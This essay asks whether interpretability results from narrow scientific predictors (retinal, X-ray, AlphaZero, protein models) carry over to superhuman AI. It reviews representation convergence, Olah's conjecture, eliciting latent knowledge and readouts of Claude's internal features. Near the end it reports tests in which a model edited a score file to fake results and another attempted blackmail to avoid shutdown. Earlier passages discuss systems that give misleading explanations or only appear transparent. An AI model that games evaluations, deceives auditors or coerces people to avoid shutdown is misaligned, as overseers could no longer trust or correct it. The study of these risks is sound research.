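In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that this difficulty affects most accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He treats every probability as conditional on some description, so the smoker's figure and the runner's figure don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't tell the woman which figure to act on.

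Three of the best-known predictors, for aftershocks, knots and elliptic curves, received quantities that scientists had already defined, and the work on each produced a short formula. Two others identified patients' sex from retinal images and race from X-rays, where doctors had seen no sign of either, and both remain at least partly unexplained. A superhuman system might resemble the first three because it learns from human data, or the other two because it detects things people miss.

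*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when people make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Researchers can therefore forecast which of a model's thousands of features they will be able to name, then use the results to check and improve their method. They can't do this for the first system that outperforms people at most things, because they have no similar series of outcomes to check against.

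A similarity is relevant only if it affects the outcome. The woman's eye colour doesn't affect her heart, and two systems both running on computer chips doesn't affect how legible they are. The views differ over which similarities between narrow predictors and superhuman AI do affect legibility.

### Shared methods and superhuman perception

Developers train scientific predictors and general AI systems in much the same way, using a program that adjusts the connections in a network little by little to reduce its errors. Researchers also study both with the same tools, such as sparse autoencoders. If the training method determines what kind of features a network forms, experience with one should apply to the other. But the features also depend on the data. The COVID-19 classifiers learned shoulder position because of how researchers had assembled the X-rays, and the same training method could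 have produced better features from better data.

Another reason is that some scientific predictors are already superhuman at their own task. Ophthalmologists had never noticed a difference between male and female retinas, but after 15 minutes of training they could tell the two apart about two thirds of the time. So experts can be partly taught to see a feature they had missed.

The retinal network may illustrate only one way of being superhuman. Its advantage seems to come from measuring faint differences and adding them up, and people can measure the same differences with software. A system could also outperform people by making plans with too many interacting steps for anyone to follow. Exaggerating an image helps people see faint differences, but there is no obvious equivalent for a plan.

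### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most ambitious argument for carrying the record over is that good models of the same world end up with similar concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a version that he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the fact that most details of a system have no effect on anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know how the air will push a piston needs only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. In symbols,

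P(distant events | every detail) ≈ P(distant events | summary)

The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such short summaries, that many kinds of mind and machine will learn roughly the same ones, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. If all three claims hold, a superhuman system would have a concept of a tree for the same reason people do, and an auditor could expect to find it.

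A concept can be natural even if people have not yet found it. Temperature was a good summary of a gas long before anyone distinguished it from heat. A more capable system might find other summaries that are just as natural but new to people. The natural slope of a knot may be a small example, since it summarises part of the knot's geometry and nobody had connected it with the signature.

### Evidence that models converge

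*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tests a related idea on actual networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows.

Huh and colleagues' main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. For each image in a captioned set, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, then do the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had higher scores when compared with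 one another.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and large ones may do so more strongly.

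For an idealised world, they also derive the convergence mathematically. Suppose that a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, and under mild conditions, its representations *f* satisfy

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant

The left side measures how similar the network makes observations *a* and *b*. The right side depends only on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Networks trained on images and on text would therefore learn the same similarities if every event produced exactly one image and one sentence, and neither lost any information. Real captions lose a lot of information. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech.

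The measured agreement is also modest. The best score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

### What the models agree on

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Several common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

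To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and recomputed the best match many times. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = max[(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), 0]

Here *c* is the level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, one widely used global measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence is local and call this a refinement of the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on shared neighbours, so their central result still holds.

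In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute the word "local". They point out that the global measures had compared distances while the local one had compared only which items were neighbours, so the tests changed two things at once. To make a global measure that doesn't compare distances, they connected all 1,024 items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size, and its rank correlation with the overlap in neighbours was 0.97.

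Some of that correlation is to be expected, because the global measure is partly local. The shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

You et al. agree that distances converge much less. They weighted each shared link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. When a 10 percent disagreement cut the weight to about 0.39, the overall scores fell to between 35 and 39 percent of their original values. At a setting ten times stricter, the scores fell to about 6 percent.

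The disagreement about distance matters more to an auditor than the dispute about scale, because a concept needs a boundary. For example, a misleading half-truth can be the nearest neighbour of a lie in two systems but be close enough to count as a lie in only one of them.

These tests also compare models with one another, not with people. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks resemble brains too, but the resemblance may be shallow. Lad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Conwell and colleagues, which found that language models predict brain activity almost entirely from information about nouns, so brains and models may simply represent the same objects. People also took the photographs, wrote the captions and designed the models, often with human performance as the goal. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds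 of intelligence are possible.

### Olah's conjecture

Human and machine concepts might not keep converging once machines surpass human ability. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap between them may have seemed to narrow as machines caught up with people, but expect superhuman machines to widen it. They argue that, by definition, we don't yet know how to do what only those machines can do. That shows we lack a skill, but we may still have the concepts to understand it. A person who can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in her head can still understand how a calculator does it.

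Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks, had a more detailed conjecture. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reports it after long discussions with Olah, but warns that the post is his own interpretation. According to this account, legibility first falls, then rises and finally falls again as models become more capable:

| Capability | Concepts | Legibility |
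|---|---|---|
| Very simple models, such as linear regression | A few plain coefficients | High |
| Weak networks | Confused, because the network lacks the capacity for the full concept | Low |
| Networks approaching human level | Increasingly clear and familiar | Rising |
| Networks beyond human level | Still clear, but increasingly alien | Falling |

The evidence covers only part of the curve. Olah had found the features of InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than those of AlexNet, an older and weaker one, but the decline in interpretability beyond human level was a guess.

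Scientific predictors are also hard to place on this curve. The retinal network outperforms humans at its task, which would put its unexplained features among the alien ones. But it is a small system trained only on retinal photographs, so its features may instead be confused versions of concepts that a better network would represent clearly. A more capable network trained on the same photographs should be easier to translate if the features are confused, and harder if they are alien.

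The protein models come closest to such a comparison, but the results are inconclusive. The larger version of ESM-2 had features for more of the biological concepts in a database, which fits the rising part of the curve. Yet the share of its features that matched any concept was no higher than in the smaller version. A larger model may learn both more human concepts and more unfamiliar ones.

Hubinger doubts that the final decline in legibility is inevitable, because the argument for it is based on an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, he thinks legibility might keep rising or plateau at a high level. But the person would then have to trust the assistants' translations.

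### Differences that bias the record

People chose the inputs and labels of the scientific predictors. The aftershock network, for example, used only quantities from seismologists' theory. These choices make concepts that people can understand look more common than they would be in a system that learns from raw data or by trial and error. The bias is smaller, and may reverse, for a system trained largely on human writing, which contains far more human concepts than a set of X-rays with one label each.

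Researchers also tended to call a translation successful once they had found one important feature. The study of judges' decisions counted as a success because it identified defendants' grooming, although much of the network's signal remained unnamed. An auditor needs to understand every feature that could lead to serious harm, so this record of successes makes the auditor's task look easier than it is.

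With narrow predictors, experiments or existing records could correct a mistaken translation. Ding and colleagues tested their rule for visual neurons on living mice, and pathologists compared the tumour fat feature with patients' survival. Researchers often won't be able to check a superhuman system's concepts this way, for example when it recommends an economic policy whose effects will take decades to appear, so the record of narrow predictors is again too encouraging. The bias is weaker for questions about the system itself, because researchers can copy it, run it millions of times and switch off its parts, which they can't do with a patient or a mouse.

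Finally, the predictors had no goals that an explanation could affect. An aftershock network gives the same forecast whatever seismologists conclude about it. If a system pursues a goal, and people will shut it down or retrain it when they dislike what they find, misleading explanations could help it reach that goal. Training could also make a system misleading even if it has no goals of its own. Hubinger describes a proposal to reward systems during training for being easy to understand, and warns that it could produce a system that only looks transparent. He also notes that auditing before release depends on the system not actively deceiving the auditor's tools. Both risks would make superhuman AI harder to explain than the record with narrow predictors suggests.

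Two other differences bias the comparison the opposite way. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a special-purpose system may do best with shortcuts, or with representations "detached from reality". A feature that only identifies the hospital helps with one badly designed task but few others. If they are right, general systems should have fewer such features than the predictors in the record.

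The predictors also could not explain what they had learned, so pathologists had to work out what the patches of tumour and fat had in common. A general system could propose definitions, produce examples and answer questions, though how much this helps depends on whether its answers reflect what it has learned.

### Answers that people would believe

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns whether such answers are reliable. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security cameras will show after each possible action. The owners want to know whether the diamond will still be there, so they train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions in plain language. They reward the reporter when its answers match their judgements.

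Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer. The two differ when the video is misleading, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera:

| Situation | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
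|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is visible and safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes it in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief hides the theft with a picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The owners can't fix this just by adding more examples. If they miss the theft in cases like the last one, they will label those cases "safe", and training will penalise the direct translator for being right. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong in this way, a perfect translator scores 99 percent and a perfect simulator scores 100. The owners could stage thefts whose outcome they know, but the reporter might still simulate a better-informed person, whom a cleverer theft would fool.

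Training may also favour the simulator because it is easier to learn. The simulator needs only a good model of people, while the translator has to connect the predictor's concepts with human ones, which becomes harder the more they differ. So the reporter may be least reliable for the alien concepts in Olah's conjecture, where people need it most. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the predictor probably has a fairly simple feature for the diamond's presence, and training is more likely to produce the translator.

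Some existing predictors have a mild version of the problem. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels came from what radiologists had written, so a network trained on them learns to predict what radiologists would write, even when they are wrong about what the patient has. The predictors of sex from retinal photographs avoided this because their labels did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the image.

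### An update that discounts the old cases

People don't have to choose between accepting the record and ignoring it. They can count each old case as a fraction of a case. Suppose that 16 of 20 past features were legible. The numbers are invented, and selective reporting would distort any real count. Let θ be the share of a superhuman system's features that people could translate, and start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If each old case has weight *w*, the estimate is

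E[θ] = (1 + 16*w*) / (2 + 20*w*)

The 1 and the 2 come from the prior, which has the same effect as one earlier success and one earlier failure. Statisticians call this method a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *w*.

| Weight of each old case | Equivalent number of cases | Estimate of θ | 95 percent range for θ | Chance that ten new features are all legible |
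|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.92 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.20–0.97 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03–0.98 | 9% |

Discounting the old cases lowers the estimate only moderately but greatly widens the range. At one-tenth weight, they are compatible with either an almost entirely legible system or a mostly illegible one.

If an auditor's decision depends on ten features, the last column is closer to what she needs. It hardly changes with the weight, because a low weight reduces the average but leaves more probability on values of θ near 1, which make ten successes in a row likely. People who disagree strongly about the reference class could therefore agree that she will probably fail to translate at least one of the ten.

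The weight should depend on how much legibility is likely to differ between the old systems and the new one. Let τ be the standard deviation of that difference. The sampling variance of the old estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008, so a rough formula for the weight is

*w* = 0.008 / (0.008 + τ²)

The weight is 0.44 if the share of legible features typically differs by 10 percentage points, and 0.1 if it typically differs by about 27. At 27 points, even an unlimited number of old cases would be worth only about 2.2 new ones, so adding more retinal and X-ray studies would hardly help.

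Evidence about τ would help more. Researchers could apply one standard of legibility to models of proteins, cells, images and language, and to small and large versions of each. Existing counts of legible features range from at most 9 percent to 52 percent, but they are based on different standards, so we can't tell from them how much legibility varies. Researchers could also use the smaller models to forecast the legible share of the next larger one before examining it. A series of accurate forecasts would justify a weight near 1, and large errors would justify a weight near 0. The case for a weight near 1 would be especially strong if the forecasts stayed accurate for systems that outperform people, such as those that play chess.

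If the old cases are biased in a known direction, giving them less weight does not correct the bias. It moves the estimate towards the prior mean, which is 0.5 here only because the prior was uniform. Someone who thinks the differences mostly make the record too encouraging should also lower the estimate. If she thinks they halve the odds of a successful translation, the full-weight estimate falls from 0.77 to about 0.63. She could defend that correction by measuring the biases separately, for example by checking how often translations that look convincing fail once experiments can test them.

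## Evidence from superhuman game players and large language models

Some existing systems are closer to superhuman AI than the scientific predictors are. Chess programs beat every human player by finding better plans, not by detecting faint patterns in images. Large language models handle many kinds of tasks and write in human language. Neither is a perfect comparison, because a chess program only plays chess and a language model learned from human writing.

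### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, so human players' ideas did not shape its features. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers assumed that a concept explained the preference and that it corresponded to a direction *v* in the activity of one layer of the network. They looked for the simplest direction on which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step:

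minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every *t* and *j*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the layer's activity *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ is its activity at the same depth in a line rejected at move *j*. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. An all-zero *v* satisfies the inequality as written, so a solver also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something. The problem is convex, so a solution that is no worse than any nearby one is also the best overall.

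The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held for 99 percent of unseen examples when the concept was a type of piece, and for 92 percent when it was a strategic theme. Strengthening a theme's direction inside the network could improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme.

To find new concepts, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts.

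The teachability filter tested whether a second network, the student, could learn a candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

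The novelty filter used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. For each set, the researchers found the main directions in which the network's activity varied, and measured how accurately a combination of *k* of them could reproduce the candidate:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a candidate only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the candidates left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

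The novelty filter depends on which positions occur in human games, not on what players know, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it. The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because nobody tried to teach people the other 98 percent.

### Results for the four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports the scores without names, and the last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

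| Player | Before | After | Reported gain in points | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards, though the fourth player solved only one more. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time. But four puzzles on one concept are not independent, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied.

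The study also had no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play moves that look unnatural. The researchers controlled for general learning when they taught the student network, but not when they taught the grandmasters. They could have shown some players AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, or tested each player on a concept that only the others had studied. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

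The lessons used examples and did not state the concept in words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster found none of the four plans before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

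Schut and colleagues describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with tactics. These ideas are all familiar, as is provoking a pawn move. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it applies such ideas, because it gives less weight to material and to rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety. If so, many of its concepts are combinations of familiar ideas. But the description is too vague for a player to use it to choose a move. Nobody has yet asked the grandmasters to state a concept and tested whether their statement helps other players, so the study provides some evidence of learning but not of translation.

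### Changes in human Go play

Go players have learned from superhuman programs for longer and in much larger numbers. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made from 1950 to 2021. Professionals made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good play.

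This evidence that people can benefit from superhuman play is stronger than the chess study's, but it shows less about how they benefit. The analysis had no comparison group of modern professionals without access to the programs, and players can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. Players may therefore have improved by learning new concepts, by using familiar concepts in new roles, or by imitating the programs.

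### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can discuss a position quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need similar words for the concepts that machines use. A new word lets people refer to a concept while they study it, even though the word doesn't explain the concept. They can also combine the word with others, as in "courthouse" and "houseboat". An invented word also avoids the misleading familiarity of a label like "sentiment neuron".

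They tested the idea on a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added embeddings for invented words and trained only those embeddings, using data on which responses were preferable. One word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. A third represented the model's own notion of a good response, so people could use it in a prompt and examine the responses.

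In later experiments, Hewitt and others trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what the words meant. They tested its descriptions by checking whether prompts containing them had the intended effect. Some descriptions included apparent synonyms that struck people as unrelated but changed the model's behaviour in a similar way.

These experiments show that a new word can give people control over a model, which is useful even without understanding. But the researchers taught the model human concepts, such as length and flattery, and teaching people a machine's concept is harder. The odd synonyms show that a word can work reliably in a prompt even when people misunderstand what it means to the model.

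### What a language model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal representations a language model can report. They worked mainly with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They first computed

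*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer and one position in the text, and *h*_final is the activity in the last layer at the same or a later position. The matrix *J* shows how a small change in *h* affects *h*_final on average. The average covers 1,000 texts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from the way one text happens to use it. The researchers then scored every word:

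scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The function norm rescales the activity, the model's own table *W* turns activity into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are a readout of what the model is primed to write about.

When Claude was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contained "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70 percent of a larger set of questions with one unstated step.

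The researchers recorded Claude's activity when they asked about a concept, then subtracted its average activity for 100 other concepts. The reportable representations accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in what remained. Yet when the researchers swapped one concept's reportable representation for another's, the new concept entered Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped the rest of the activity.

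Much of what is outside this set concerns grammar and routine bookkeeping. For example, Claude keeps track of a line's length to break it at the right place. While Claude was tracking the length, the readouts contained no numbers, and altering the directions for numbers did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same alteration changed the answer from 46 to 65.

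A representation can therefore be outside the reportable set even when people understand the concept, as everyone does with the length of a line. The 93 or 94 percent is a share of variance, not of concepts, and it doesn't measure how much of the model is beyond human understanding.

The method starts from the model's vocabulary, so it can't find a concept that has no one-word name. Even "prompt injection", the name for hidden instructions that hijack a model, appears only as two separate words. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they failed to recognise. Those readouts are a natural place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but nobody has yet counted them systematically.

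### Proofs that computers can check

People may be able to understand a system's final output, the reasoning text it writes while working, or the internal features that produce both. They can understand one of these without understanding the others. People can also sometimes trust a final output they don't understand, as in recent AI mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, which it attributed to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

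Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports mixed reactions. Andrew Sutherland, whose computations had clarified the murmurations of elliptic curves, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says that if he had received one of the papers as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

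A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed some technical difficulties from his research, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). But Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays the same *Financial Times* report, quotes him saying he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof even now.

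A Lean proof may also differ from the explanation that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper carefully could therefore have learned a different argument from the one the computer checked.

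People also have to understand what the computer has proved. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Checking the statements is a smaller task than following a whole proof, and an auditor could use the same approach wherever she can state a requirement exactly. But she can't use it for many of the requirements that matter most, such as not misleading a customer, because nobody has defined them exactly.

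### Why the manuscripts are hard to understand

A proof may be obscure because it is badly written, is very long, or uses an idea that nobody has yet identified, so obscurity is not necessarily evidence of a concept beyond human understanding. A Lean proof builds on definitions that people can read, so it can express every step in human terms, but readers may still not understand why the result is true.

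In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He said that answers now often come before explanations. Vedomosti reports that mathematicians were still assessing the proof in late November, although some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people had built. If she is right, a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years may not have required wholly unfamiliar concepts.

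Rewriting the proofs would help tell the explanations apart. If the problem is bad writing, better prose should fix it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people had already edited OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability. If a proof is just long, experts should understand each part even if they can't keep the whole in mind. An unidentified idea might turn up in several proofs until someone defined it, as mathematicians did with the natural slope. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas in these papers if they come to understand them. Such uses would be good evidence that some of the ideas are concepts and not just steps in one proof.

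### Reasoning text and internal features

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read this text without special tools. But OpenAI has reported that the reasoning text became less informative in GPT-6 Astra. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results.

Gurnee and colleagues show that a model can also carry out steps without writing them down. They asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the readouts showed "nine" and then "seven", but neither word appeared in its output. Written steps can still help the model reach an answer. When the researchers suppressed the most active reportable representations, Claude's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it didn't.

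Internal features can show an auditor something that the model's text omits. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the readout of its internal features contained "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. In another, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 trials to 13.

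This is good evidence that the features affected the model's behaviour, and it would have been hard to obtain from the text alone. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every dangerous plan would appear in the readouts. A harmful habit might become as automatic as breaking a line at the right place, or depend on a concept that no single word expresses.

### Agreement with the scientific record

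These cases mostly match the record of scientific predictors. AlphaZero's concepts resemble the tumour fat feature because people seem to have learned from examples something that a short description captures only loosely. Claude's readouts resemble the descriptions of visual neurons in monkeys because both are limited to existing words.

Selective reporting affects these cases too. OpenAI published results for only 372 of about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has urged it to release the ones its model failed to solve. Even that would not show how many of the successful proofs people can understand. To measure that, someone would have to ask mathematicians to explain the proofs.

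Artifacts such as traces of a hospital's equipment have no equivalent in chess, where the rules decide who wins, or in a proof that a computer has checked against the right statement. Researchers are therefore less likely to mistake a shortcut for a discovery in these cases than with the X-ray classifiers.

None of the studies properly tests Olah's conjecture that concepts become harder to understand as systems move beyond human ability. In the experiments with one unstated step, replacing the intermediate concept worked in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The success rate did not fall in the larger models, but the researchers had chosen questions whose intermediate steps people could already name. A proper test would sample concepts from AlphaZero at several stages of its training, including those that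 failed the teachability filter, and measure how many people could learn.
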